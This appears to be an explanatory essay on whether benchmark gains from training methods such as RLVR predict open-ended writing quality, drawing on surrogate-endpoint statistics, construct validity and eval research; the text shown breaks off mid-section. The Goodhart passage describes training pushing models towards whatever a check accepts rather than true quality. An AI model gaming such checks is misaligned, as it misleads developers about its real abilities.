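# Do gains on verifiable benchmarks show that a training method improves open-ended quality?

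## The two claims and the gap between them

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, measure much of their progress on problems that a program can check. The program compares the solution of a mathematics problem with an answer key, or runs a piece of code against tests. People also use these models for essays, advice, page designs and research plans, which have no answer key. When a new training method raises a model's scores on the checkable problems, developers and commentators often conclude that the model has become better at this other work too. That second claim may be true, but the scores alone do not establish it.

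GPT-5.2 illustrates the gap. When OpenAI launched the model in December 2025, *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported a score of 80.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems to fix, up from 76.3% for GPT-5.1, and 100% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, up from 94.0%. At a developer town hall in late January 2026, a questioner told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that users found GPT-5.2's writing "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with that of GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. "I think we just screwed that up," Altman replied, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He explained that OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that with limited bandwidth "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another." GPT-4.5, whose writing these users preferred, had scored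 only 38.0% on SWE-bench Verified.

Higher benchmark scores therefore don't guarantee better prose, since GPT-5.2 scored higher than GPT-4.5 but wrote worse. The case supports little beyond that. Altman blamed neglect, and a company that works on code and neglects prose may ship poor prose whether or not the work on code harms it. The two models also differ in more than their emphasis on code. OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as a very large model, made chiefly by scaling up pre-training, the phase in which a model learns from a large amount of text, and its size may partly explain its prose. OpenAI published no controlled comparison of the two models' writing, so the evidence consists of users' complaints and Altman's concession.

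Not all open-ended work got worse. On GDPval, a test in which expert judges compare a model's work with that of professionals in 44 occupations, GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of comparisons, up from 38.8% for GPT-5. GPT-5.2 had some new tools, so training may not account for all of that gain. *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, a review that gathered users' reactions, reports that many users disliked the model's personality. One thought GPT-5.1 was much better for brainstorming, but another called GPT-5.2 "pretty good as an idea generator". The model also came third on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence. Someone could therefore use this release to argue either that benchmark gains carry over to open-ended work or that they don't.

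### The basic terms

A **verifiable benchmark** is a test set that a fixed check can score. In AIME, for example, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so the check only compares two numbers. For code, the check is usually a set of unit tests, which are small programs that run the code on known inputs and look for the expected outputs.

**Open-ended quality** is how good an output is for a task with many acceptable answers and no complete automatic check. For example, OpenAI advertised a later model with a request for a short, moving poem about a Philadelphia mailman on his last round. Thousands of quite different poems might move a reader. A program can confirm that a poem is short and contains a mailman, but not that it is moving.

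**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** uses the fixed check as a training signal. Suppose the answer to a problem is 204 and the model writes eight attempts, three of which end in 204. Those three get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more probable. In this simple version, the reward depends only on the final number, so a muddled derivation that reaches 204 gets the same reward as a clear one. This gives some reason to doubt that the training will teach the model to write clear derivations.

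When a task has no answer key, developers can train a **reward model** to imitate human choices. People read two replies to the same request and pick the better one. From many such choices, the reward model learns to give each reply a score, *r*. In the usual formulation, the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so a reply that scores one point higher should be preferred about 73% of the time. Developers then train the main model to produce replies with high scores.

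A **model judge** is similar to a reward model, but it is used to grade what a system has written rather than to shape what the system learns to write. For example, a researcher might give a language model two cover letters for the same job and ask which an employer would rather receive.

A **win rate** is the share of paired comparisons in which one system's output beat the other's, so 50% is parity. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) reports three win rates from human testers who compared GPT-4.5 with the company's earlier model GPT-4o. The Decoder lists them as 56.8% for creative intelligence, 63.2% for professional questions and 57.0% for everyday ones. These rates don't show how strongly the testers preferred GPT-4.5's outputs, or why.

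### Three claims, each harder to support

The **benchmark claim** is that a training method raises scores on verifiable benchmarks. To support it, a researcher needs to compare two versions, or arms, of the same starting model, one trained with the method and one without, and otherwise treated alike. Both are tested on problems that neither saw in training, with enough problems and repeated runs to rule out luck. This comparison is routine, but a product launch doesn't provide it. GPT-5.2 scored higher than GPT-5.1, for example, but the two products may differ in data, size and a dozen training methods, so we can't tell from the scores how much each difference contributed.

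The **quality claim** is that the method improves open-ended quality on a stated range of tasks. To test it, the researcher still needs the two arms, plus a fair sample of those tasks, outputs from both arms, and a way to judge the outputs that measures the quality being claimed. Judging is the hardest part because people are slow and disagree with one another, and model judges have their own weaknesses. Benchmark results can't replace this step, because even a perfect AIME score doesn't measure the quality of a legal memo.

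In its launch post, OpenAI moved from one claim to the other in a single sentence. Right after reporting 80% on SWE-bench Verified, it wrote that for everyday professional use this "translates into" a model that more reliably debugs production code and refactors large codebases. The inference is fairly modest because debugging at a company resembles the benchmark's problems, but it gets weaker as the work becomes less like them. OpenAI also quoted early testers who liked the results.

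The strongest claim is the **prediction claim**: for methods of this class, a benchmark gain alone is enough to forecast a quality gain. If this were true, developers could skip judging the essays and use the benchmark as a surrogate, a measure that stands in for the outcome of interest because it is cheaper or quicker to obtain. One successful method cannot establish the claim, however carefully it is studied. Even if RLVR on mathematics raised both AIME scores and the quality of legal memos, the next method might raise only the AIME scores. Establishing the claim requires measuring both benchmark and quality gains across many methods, including some that barely moved the benchmark, to see whether the size of the benchmark gain predicts the size of the quality gain.

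### Two forms of the inference

People reach the quality claim from verifiable tasks by two routes, and the routes have different weak points.

On the *transfer* route, a developer trains a model on checkable tasks and concludes that it is better in general. The argument is that hard math and coding problems exercise abilities that all good work needs, such as keeping track of a long chain of steps, noticing one's own mistakes and abandoning a bad plan. Altman holds a version of this view. Stellar Moments' *OpenAI Town Hall with Sam Altman* (2026) reports that he called intelligence "a surprisingly fungible thing" in the same answer in which he conceded the failure of GPT-5.2's prose, and that he expected a model good at code to be able to write well too, at least in the sense of thinking clearly. The two remarks are compatible, because an ability may be available for writing and still need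 some training to show there. But anyone who accepts both has given up the idea that the benefit arrives automatically. A transfer experiment would test this route by training a model on checkable tasks, then scoring both it and a control on open-ended ones.

The *test-bed* route starts instead with a method meant for uncheckable work, which a researcher tries on checkable tasks because their answers are known. Suppose a model criticises its own essay drafts and trains on the ones it prefers. Nobody can say with certainty whether the essays improve. The researcher therefore runs the same procedure on mathematics, withholding the answer key during training and using it only to score the model's answers afterwards. If accuracy has risen, the model's self-criticism must have carried some information about which attempts were good.

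Testing a method on verifiable problems first is sensible, since it is very hard to repair a method when one cannot tell whether it works. But errors are easier to detect in mathematics than in essays. A mathematical step either follows or does not, and correct solutions reach the same answer, so even a crude vote among several attempts will often find it. Good essays on one question do not converge in this way, and a critic that reliably catches a wrong sum may miss a weak argument, or may simply prefer the longer draft. A gain on mathematics therefore shows that the method can work where errors are relatively easy to detect, but whether it improves essays still has to be tested on essays.

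The transfer route therefore raises doubt about whether the skill extends to tasks the model never trained on, while the test-bed route raises doubt about whether the training signal stays informative when there are no right answers. Evidence that resolves one doubt may not address the other.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced a similar difficulty in measuring traits like personality, which nobody can observe directly and which they had to infer from test scores. They use the term **construct validity** for the degree to which a score supports claims about what it is said to measure. Validity depends on the claim as well as the score, so the same score can be good evidence for a narrow claim but poor evidence for a broad one.

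Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, use GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, as an example. The phenomenon it targets is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the key. They consider it generally valid for grade-school mathematics, although contamination (test problems appearing in training data) has probably inflated scores over time. They are less confident when readers extend the result from "math problems" to "logical reasoning", partly because the problems also demand reading comprehension and nobody has separated the two. They also note that AIME contestants can't use calculators, so the problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and a high score does not predict how well a model will handle large numbers. If a score can fail to generalize even within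 mathematics, there is little reason to assume that it extends to prose.

Correlations between tests are one way to check such claims. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two conditions from measurement theory. Tests of the same ability should agree with each other (*convergent validity*), and they should agree less with tests of other things (*discriminant validity*). If scores on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, correlate no more strongly with scores on FrontierMath, a much harder set, than with scores on a geography quiz, it is hard to argue that the two mathematics tests measure anything specifically mathematical.

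The simplest formula that expresses these conditions writes each score as λθ + ε, where θ is a hidden ability of the model, λ is how heavily the benchmark depends on that ability, and ε is everything specific to the benchmark, including chance. The formula applies to training gains as well as correlations. A training method can raise a score by raising θ, or it can raise ε, for instance by teaching the model the benchmark's answer format or its most common types of problem. The score alone doesn't show which of the two rose. Only a gain in θ can improve an essay, and only to the extent that essays also depend on θ.

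Bean and colleagues reviewed the literature to see how often the makers of benchmarks attend to any of this. They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers selected 445 papers that each introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. A reviewer then answered 21 questions about each paper.

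Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. But 47.8% of those definitions were of contested concepts, which have many possible definitions or no clear one, so only about two papers in five had a definition that most researchers would accept. Of all the papers, 53.4% gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks. Most of the benchmarks were built for answers that a program can check: 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, compared with 17.1% for model judges and 13.0% for human ratings.

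These figures call for some caution because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, some of which are very important in product launches. Still, the coding errors would have to be very large for the true figure to be reassuring when the reported one is 16%.

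Bean and colleagues draw eight recommendations from the review. They ask authors to define the phenomenon; to measure only that phenomenon, so that a requirement such as a strict answer format does not lower the score; to sample tasks that represent the whole range; to acknowledge the limits of reused datasets; to prepare for contamination, for example by holding some problems back; to compare models with proper statistics; to analyze the models' errors; and to argue explicitly for the benchmark's validity. The first recommendation includes the advice that matters most for open-ended work, which is to measure each component of a phenomenon separately.

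### Why "quality" has to come apart

A reader who calls a report good may mean that it is accurate, easy to follow, useful for the job in hand, or original compared with the standard treatments. These qualities can change independently, and with GPT-5.2 they apparently did. OpenAI reported that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1, using other models to detect the errors, while users complained that the text was hard to read. Wilkins's *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT* also reports a reviewer's complaints of a "flatter tone" and worse translation, which are separate faults. Altman himself hoped for clear thought rather than beautiful prose, and a training method might well improve one without improving the other.

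Some attributes are also much easier to put a number on than others. *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI's March 2026 announcement of a successor model, notes that problems of tone and conversational flow "don't always show up in benchmarks". For accuracy, it reports that on questions in fields such as medicine and law, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) fell by 26.8% with web access and 19.7% without. For "stronger writing", it prints two poems about a mailman, one from each model, and explains why OpenAI thought the new one was better. The new poem may be better, but one pair of poems chosen by the seller can only illustrate the claim.

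A single overall score does not solve the problem, because somebody has to decide how much each attribute counts. Suppose a training method makes legal memos ten points more accurate and ten points less clear. A court lawyer who checks every citation might call that an improvement, while a client with five minutes to read the memo might call it a decline. Two researchers could then report opposite effects on "quality" from the same memos, and neither would be mistaken. The claim that "RLVR improves writing" is too vague for any study to refute. An example of a refutable claim is that RLVR on mathematics and code makes a model's contract summaries clearer to practising lawyers, and no less accurate, than those of the same model without it.

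## When a gain on one measure predicts a gain on another

Medical researchers have long faced a similar problem. They may have to follow thousands of patients for years to find out whether a heart drug saves lives. A trial that measures blood pressure, which changes within weeks, can be smaller and shorter. Statisticians call blood pressure a *surrogate endpoint* in such a trial, and death the *true endpoint*. Under the prediction claim, a benchmark would be a surrogate endpoint for open-ended quality, so the conditions that medical statisticians worked out for surrogate endpoints apply to benchmarks too.

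### Prentice's criterion

In the 1980s, researchers often called a measure a surrogate if it correlated well enough with the true endpoint. In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, the statistician Prentice (1989) called a measure a surrogate only if a test for a treatment effect on it is also a valid test for an effect on the true endpoint.

To make this checkable, write T for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the true outcome. In simplified form, Prentice's criterion is that S must help to predict Y, and that

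P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S).

The surrogate has to capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, so once we know a patient's surrogate measurements, learning which treatment the patient received doesn't change our forecast of the outcome.

This condition is hard to meet, as Prentice showed with breast cancer screening. Deaths take years to accumulate, so researchers hoped to judge screening programmes by how many women developed advanced cancer. The condition places two requirements on the definition of "advanced", and a definition that meets one may well fail the other. The definition must be broad enough that cancers outside it carry almost no risk of death, and narrow enough that screened and unscreened women with an advanced cancer are equally likely to die.

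Prentice also pointed out that a measure works as a surrogate only for comparing particular treatments. Blood pressure may work for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but it is unlikely to work for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol, because those drugs can prevent heart disease without changing blood pressure much. Similarly, a mathematics benchmark might be a good surrogate for comparing two ways of cleaning a model's training text, because cleaning affects everything the model learns, but a poor one for comparing two amounts of RLVR on mathematics.

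Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* that the condition rules out any direct effect of the treatment on the outcome that bypasses the surrogate, and any effect through an unmeasured intermediate variable. A training method could easily break both rules. For example, it might make a model's explanations terser, which changes how its essays read but not its final answers to mathematics problems. Medical researchers rarely find surrogates that meet the standard either. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for people who plan trials, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

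### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve a surrogate measure that correlates strongly with the outcome and still make the outcome worse. Statisticians call this the **surrogate paradox**, and people have died from treatments that had this effect.

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that begin in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. These patients run a higher risk of sudden death, and some drugs suppress the extra beats, so doctors had reason to expect the drugs to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), doctors first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients and, for 1,727 of them, found one that suppressed the extra beats. They then randomly assigned those 1,727 patients to keep taking an active drug or to take a placebo. The comparison therefore included only patients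 whose surrogate measure, the extra beats, had already improved on a drug.

Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients who took encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 who took a placebo (3.0%). The drugs multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

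CAST proves that the paradox can happen, but one trial can't show how often it does. The trial also included only a narrow group of patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors later applied the result to heart conditions that the trial hadn't covered. Similarly, a benchmark that was misleading about one training method might still be informative about another.

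*Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple model in which a surrogate and an outcome are strongly correlated even though the treatment moves them in opposite directions. The surrogate is S = A + αX + noise, and the outcome is Y = −A + αX + noise. A is 1 for treated cases and 0 for the rest, X is some other trait that half the cases have, and the noise has variance 1. The treatment always raises S by one point and lowers Y by one point. The correlation between S and Y is (α² − 1)/(α² + 5), which is high when X has a large effect on both. With α = 10, it is 99/105, or 0.94.

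Suppose that X is whether a model is large or small, A is whether its developer used a new training method, S is its benchmark score and Y is the quality of its essays. Large models do far better than small ones on both measures, so S and Y are almost perfectly correlated across the models. If the method raises every model's benchmark score but makes its essays worse, a developer who relied on that correlation would adopt the method and get worse essays.

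Even in an experiment that randomizes the training method, other causes can still make the surrogate and the outcome move together. Margueritte and colleagues explain that randomizing the treatment makes its effect on the outcome measurable but doesn't randomize the surrogate.

The paradox can also arise when a treatment helps in some areas and harms in others. For example, a benchmark might have 60 algebra problems and 40 problems that require careful reading. If a method gains ten correct answers in algebra and loses five in reading, the total rises by five. But if essays depend on careful reading and hardly at all on algebra, they will get worse, even though the method raised the score and models with higher scores wrote better essays.

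### From patients to product changes

Correlation isn't enough, and Prentice's criterion is too strict to be of much use. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026), who works at Spotify, proposes what to look for instead when a company sells products built on language models. Suppose an engineer rewrites the prompt for a customer-support agent. The team can run an *eval*, which in his example scores the new agent's replies to a sample of support tickets. It can also run an *A/B test*, which randomly assigns customers to the old agent or the new one and compares how often their problems get resolved. The A/B test measures what the company cares about but takes longer, so Schultzberg asks when the team can skip it.

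He distinguishes four things people may mean when they call an eval valid. *Output-level* validity means that the eval's verdicts on individual replies agree with human verdicts. *Cross-system* validity means that the eval ranks models in the same order as people do. *Unit-level* surrogacy is Prentice's condition, applied to the individual users in one experiment. *Trial-level* surrogacy, which he takes from research on clinical trials, means that eval gains predict gains in resolved problems across many changes to the product.

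Only trial-level surrogacy would let the team predict how a change will affect customers from how much it raised the eval. High agreement with human graders isn't enough, because the eval could be right about 95% of replies while the changes that raise it mostly improve replies to customers who would have solved the problem anyway. Cross-system validity isn't enough either, because two models from different companies differ in far more than one prompt.

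Schultzberg proves that unit-level surrogacy neither implies trial-level surrogacy nor follows from it. The proof that it doesn't imply trial-level surrogacy uses a series of changes, each of which raises the surrogate by either 1 or 2 points. Within any one change, the surrogate fully explains the outcome, so Prentice's condition holds. But the value of a point varies between changes. A higher surrogate is good for users in half the changes and bad for them in the other half, with the values set so that the total effect on the outcome is always +1 or −1. For example, a 2-point gain at half a unit of benefit per point gives +1, while a 2-point gain at half a unit of harm per point gives −1. The chance of harm is 50% whether the surrogate rose by 1 or 2 points, so the eval gain is useless for the decision.

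Longer replies might please users when an engineer has added missing steps and annoy them when the engineer has added disclaimers. Length could completely explain the users' reactions in both cases, but a team that knew only that replies had become longer would not know which reaction to expect.

The other half of the proof shows that a team can sometimes safely decide on the eval alone even when Prentice's condition fails. Suppose every change has exactly the same average effect on the surrogate as on the outcome, so the eval gain perfectly predicts the average outcome gain, but each person's surrogate measurement also contains random noise. If a treated user and an untreated user have the same measurement, we should still expect a better outcome for the treated one, because the measurement is partly luck and the treatment effect is real. This expected difference violates Prentice's condition.

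Schultzberg's paper is about product evals and A/B tests, but its logic extends to training methods because both cases involve predicting one effect from another. The training method replaces the product change, the benchmark replaces the eval, and open-ended quality replaces resolved problems. The practical conditions are harder to meet. The method depends on a record of comparable past changes, and Schultzberg's example uses 200. A company may collect 200 prompt changes through its normal work, but each new entry in a record of training methods would require at least one training run and a careful evaluation of open-ended work. Schultzberg also assumes that the past changes and the next one come from the same population, which he calls the strongest assumption in the paper. That assumption is harder to justify for a new training method, which is often interesting because it differs from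 earlier ones.

### What noise does to the record

Even with a good record, a simple correlation between past eval gains and past online gains would mislead the team, because the eval estimates gains from a limited number of tickets and the A/B test from a limited number of customers.

Schultzberg works through an example, with effects in percentage points. The true eval effects of past changes have a variance of 4, and measurement error adds a variance of 1. The *reliability* of the eval effects, the share of their observed variance that is real, is therefore 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The true effects on resolved problems are much smaller, with a variance of 0.09, and error adds another 0.09, so their reliability is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. He sets the true R² at 0.6, which means that eval effects account for 60% of the variation in the true online effects. The R² that the team would observe is the product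 of the three numbers:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

A team that saw 0.24 might give up on an eval that was quite informative. If the team knows how noisy its measurements are, it can subtract the error variance before calculating R². Schultzberg ran simulations with 200 past changes, a true R² of 0.5, and as much noise as real variation. The uncorrected estimates averaged about 0.13 and the corrected ones about 0.53. The corrected estimates still had a typical error of 0.17, so they are quite uncertain even with 200 changes.

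The correction can also make an eval look better than it is. It assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated, which may be false if the team calculates both from the same conversations. When the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the corrected R² was 0.98, although the true value was 0.6.

The estimate can also be wrong if the record contains only changes that had already passed a screen on the eval. Screening narrows the range of observed eval effects, so subtracting the full error variance can remove too much variation. In one of Schultzberg's examples, this turns a true R² of 0.6 into an apparent R² of 1. The literature on training methods is probably screened in this way, because a method that raised no benchmark is hard to publish. An estimate of the link between benchmark gains and quality gains based on published methods would have to account for the unpublished failures.

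Pooling different kinds of change can make eval effects and online effects correlate even when they are unrelated within each kind. Suppose there are two equally large classes of change, and within each class, eval effects and online effects are unrelated and have a variance of 1. The changes in one class average −3 on both measures, and those in the other average +3. When a team pools the classes, the difference between their averages adds 9 to each variance and creates a covariance of 9, so R² is 9²/(10 × 10) = 0.81. Despite the high R², the team can use the eval only to predict which class a change belongs to, which it already knew, and not to find the better changes within a class.

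Schultzberg also simulated a milder case with two classes of change. One class resembled prompt changes and had an R² of 0.72, and the other resembled swaps of the underlying model and had an R² of 0.02. The pooled R² was 0.27, which describes neither class. He then took a rule fitted to the pooled record, which was supposed to keep the error rate to at most 5%, and applied it to the model swaps. Of the swaps released under the rule, 10.6% had no benefit or did harm. He regards correlations across whole models as the extreme case of pooling, because those models differ so widely in ability.

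### How much risk a gain leaves

Suppose the team has avoided these problems and knows the true relationship. If a new prompt raises the eval by 3 points, how likely is it to do nothing for customers, or to harm them?

Schultzberg assumes that the true effects follow a bivariate normal distribution, so each has a bell curve and the relationship between them is a straight line with even scatter. In his example, the average change raises the eval by 0.5 points and resolved problems by 0.05 points. With a true R² of 0.6 and variances of 4 and 0.09, the covariance between the two effects is √(0.6 × 4 × 0.09) = 0.465. The calculation for a 3-point gain has three steps.

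1. The expected online effect rises by 0.465/(4 + 1) = 0.093 for each point of observed eval gain. The new prompt is 2.5 points above the average change, so its expected effect is 0.05 + 0.093 × 2.5 = 0.282 points.
2. The eval leaves some of the variance in online effects unexplained: 0.09 − 0.465²/5 = 0.0468. The standard deviation is the square root of this, 0.216.
3. Zero lies 0.282/0.216 = 1.31 standard deviations below the expected effect. The chance that a normal variable falls that far below its mean is 9.6%.

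The same steps with an R² of 0.2, and with no eval at all, give the other rows of this table.

| What the team knows | Expected online effect (points) | Standard deviation | Chance of no benefit or harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 3-point eval gain, R² = 0.6 | 0.282 | 0.216 | 9.6% |
| A 3-point eval gain, R² = 0.2 | 0.184 | 0.275 | 25.1% |
| No eval result | 0.050 | 0.300 | 43.4% |

The eval is useful in both cases. Even with an R² of 0.2, it cuts the risk of no benefit from 43% to 25%, which is a good reason to try this prompt before others. Whether the team should skip the A/B test depends on how much risk it will accept, but 25% is a lot for a change it could test.

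Running the eval on more tickets would only partly reduce the risk. If the team measured the 3-point gain with no error, the risk would fall from 9.6% to 3.6% with an R² of 0.6, but only from 25% to 21% with an R² of 0.2. In the second case, most of the uncertainty comes from the weak relationship between the eval and the outcome, which more tickets would not strengthen. Adding problems to a benchmark would have the same limitation.

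Under the rule Schultzberg derives from this calculation, a team ships a change if the chance of no benefit is at most 10%, abandons it if the chance of a benefit is at most 10%, and otherwise runs an A/B test. In the example with an R² of 0.6, the team ships changes that raise the eval score by at least 2.94 points, abandons those that lower it by at least 3.02, and tests the rest. It ships only 14% of changes and abandons 6%, so it still has to test about 80%. With an R² of 0.3, the shipping threshold rises to 4.84 points, and fewer than 3% of changes reach it.

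These percentages come from values that Schultzberg chose for illustration, so they aren't estimates for any real product or training method. They also depend on the normal model. When he drew one change in five from a second group with a weaker link, he estimated the overall R² almost correctly, but 26% of shipped changes had no benefit or did harm, when the share was supposed to be at most 10%. In other settings too, a moderately strong relationship supports a decision only when the gain is unusually large.

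### A test on real headlines

Schultzberg then tried the rule on data from Upworthy, an American media site that used to show different headlines for the same article to different readers and count the clicks. Each headline test is a small A/B test, so the archive contains many changes with measured online effects, which the rule requires. He excluded tests from a period when the site's randomization had failed, required a minimum number of views, and took one pair of headlines from each remaining test, which left 183 changes.

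He had GPT-4o-mini rate each headline five times, from 0 to 100, on how clearly it told readers what they would get. He then compared each change in clarity with the change in clicks. The estimated reliabilities were 0.93 for clarity and 0.74 for clicks, high enough that noise could not have hidden a strong relationship. Even after correcting for noise, R² was only 0.023.

The relationship was so weak that the rule required a headline to raise the clarity rating by at least 134 points to ship without an A/B test. The scale has only 100 points, so all 183 changes went to an A/B test.

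Clarity is an unlikely predictor of clicks, because a headline can attract clicks by withholding the point of the article. Schultzberg chose it deliberately to show that a precise eval can still fail to predict the outcome, so the result doesn't show that model-based evals are generally poor surrogates. He also divided the headlines into ten classes by the kind of edit. Within these classes R² ranged up to 0.15, but each had only 9 to 27 changes, too few to establish a relationship or rule one out. The test does show that the rule gives sensible results when the evidence is weak. A team that shipped the clearest headlines would have been choosing almost at random with respect to clicks.

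### When the proxy becomes the target

So far the relationship between the two measures has stayed fixed, but using it to make decisions can change it. The best-known statement of this is **Goodhart's law**, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

Part of the problem is an ordinary effect of picking the highest score. In the formula from the previous section, a benchmark score is λθ + ε, where θ is the ability we care about and ε is everything specific to the benchmark. Suppose λ is 1, and that θ and ε are independent, normally distributed and equally variable across a hundred candidate models. If a developer picks the model with the highest score, and it is 4 points above average, we should expect only 2 of those points to come from θ. A developer who expected all 4 would be disappointed, but the shortfall was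 predictable and the choice was still a good one.

More seriously, optimisation can produce gains in ε that hardly existed before. In a school that has never graded essays on length, longer essays may be better on average because students with more to say write more. If a teacher notices this and starts to reward length, students will soon pad their essays. The original correlation was real, but it held only because students had no reason to pad. RLVR similarly pushes models towards whatever the check accepts, so a correlation measured across models before such training is weak evidence about what happens after it.

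Schultzberg simulated this kind of failure for the support agent. At first, a larger true eval gain means a larger expected benefit for customers. After a certain date, this holds only up to an eval gain of 2 points, and each further point lowers the expected benefit by 0.08 points. The team keeps applying its old rule and ships about 19 changes per period, but 31% of them now have no benefit or do harm, which is three times the promised maximum.

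The team is also unlikely to notice, because it runs A/B tests only on changes with middling eval results, and the relationship has broken down mainly among changes with large gains, which it ships without a test. In Schultzberg's simulations, a statistical monitor on the remaining A/B tests detected the break in only 1.7% of runs. He also proves that whatever the rate of harmful releases, even 100%, the team could see exactly the same data as if the rule were working perfectly. More sophisticated analysis can't reveal the problem, because the necessary data don't exist.

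His remedy is to create those data with **audit experiments**. The team randomly picks some of the changes it would otherwise ship on the eval alone and A/B tests them. Because the choice is random, the audited changes represent all the shipped ones. In the simulation, auditing 40% of them detected the break in 96% of runs, typically within three or four periods, and the team then went back to testing everything. This reduced the number of harmful releases over the rest of each run from 59 to 23. Schultzberg built the break into the simulation and used a fairly high audit rate, so detection would take longer with a subtler drift or a lower audit rate.

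For training methods, the equivalent would be to have people judge essays, memos or designs from models trained with a random sample of the methods that developers had already accepted on benchmark scores. The sample has to include methods with the largest benchmark gains, because developers are most tempted to accept those without further checks and, if Goodhart's law applies, their benchmark scores are the most likely to be misleading.

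## Whether models that score higher also do better open-ended work

Measuring how each of many training methods affects both benchmarks and open-ended work would be expensive, but scores for hundreds of finished models are already public. These scores provide the best case for inferring open-ended quality from benchmarks.

### One ranking on many tests

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared model rankings across pairs of benchmarks, using the models tested on both. A rank correlation is 1 when the models are in the same order on both benchmarks and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics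 test.

Psychologists describe a similar pattern in people with a **latent-factor model**. It applies the formula λθ + ε to a table of scores, with a separate ability θ for each AI model and a separate λ, called the *loading*, for each benchmark. Researchers usually fit it in three steps.

1. They put all the benchmarks on the same scale and calculate the correlation between every pair.
2. If a single ability explains all the overlap, the correlation between two benchmarks should equal the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, imply a correlation of 0.72. An algorithm searches for the loadings whose products best match the real correlations.
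3. If one factor fits poorly, they add another. A common rule is to keep a factor only if it explains more variation than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size.

Studies of language models usually find that one factor explains much of the variation in scores. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found that it explained 66% across 591 models, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) covered 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. The largest component, which is similar to a factor, explained 79%.

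In human intelligence tests, the figure is typically 40 to 50%. The 2023 study suggests its figure may be inflated because its tests were so alike. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks, and samples that small can mislead. In the same paper, the correlation between a coding test and a test of hard general knowledge was just 0.04.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

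The Epoch Capabilities Index turns the idea of a general factor into a single number for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that model *m* gets the following score on benchmark *b*:

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If α is 2, a model half a unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model one unit above it should score 88%. Because the formula includes difficulty, the method can compare models tested on different benchmarks, as long as enough other models were tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks.

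They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They then checked the capability estimates against *time horizons*, which measure how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops below a set level. A line fitted to the two measures for about 60% of the models predicted the time horizons of the rest with an R² of 0.85. Individual benchmarks predicted them less accurately, with a median R² of 0.62.

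This suggests that the index measures something beyond the quirks of its individual tests. But a time horizon depends on whether a model completes a task, so it is weak evidence of how good an essay or a design is. Epoch AI also leaves out benchmarks with Elo-style ratings, which come from wins and losses in paired comparisons, because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1. So the index can't show whether benchmark scores agree with human preferences.

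### Agreement with human votes

Leaderboards such as LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, provide more direct evidence. Visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer, and the site calculates ratings from the votes.

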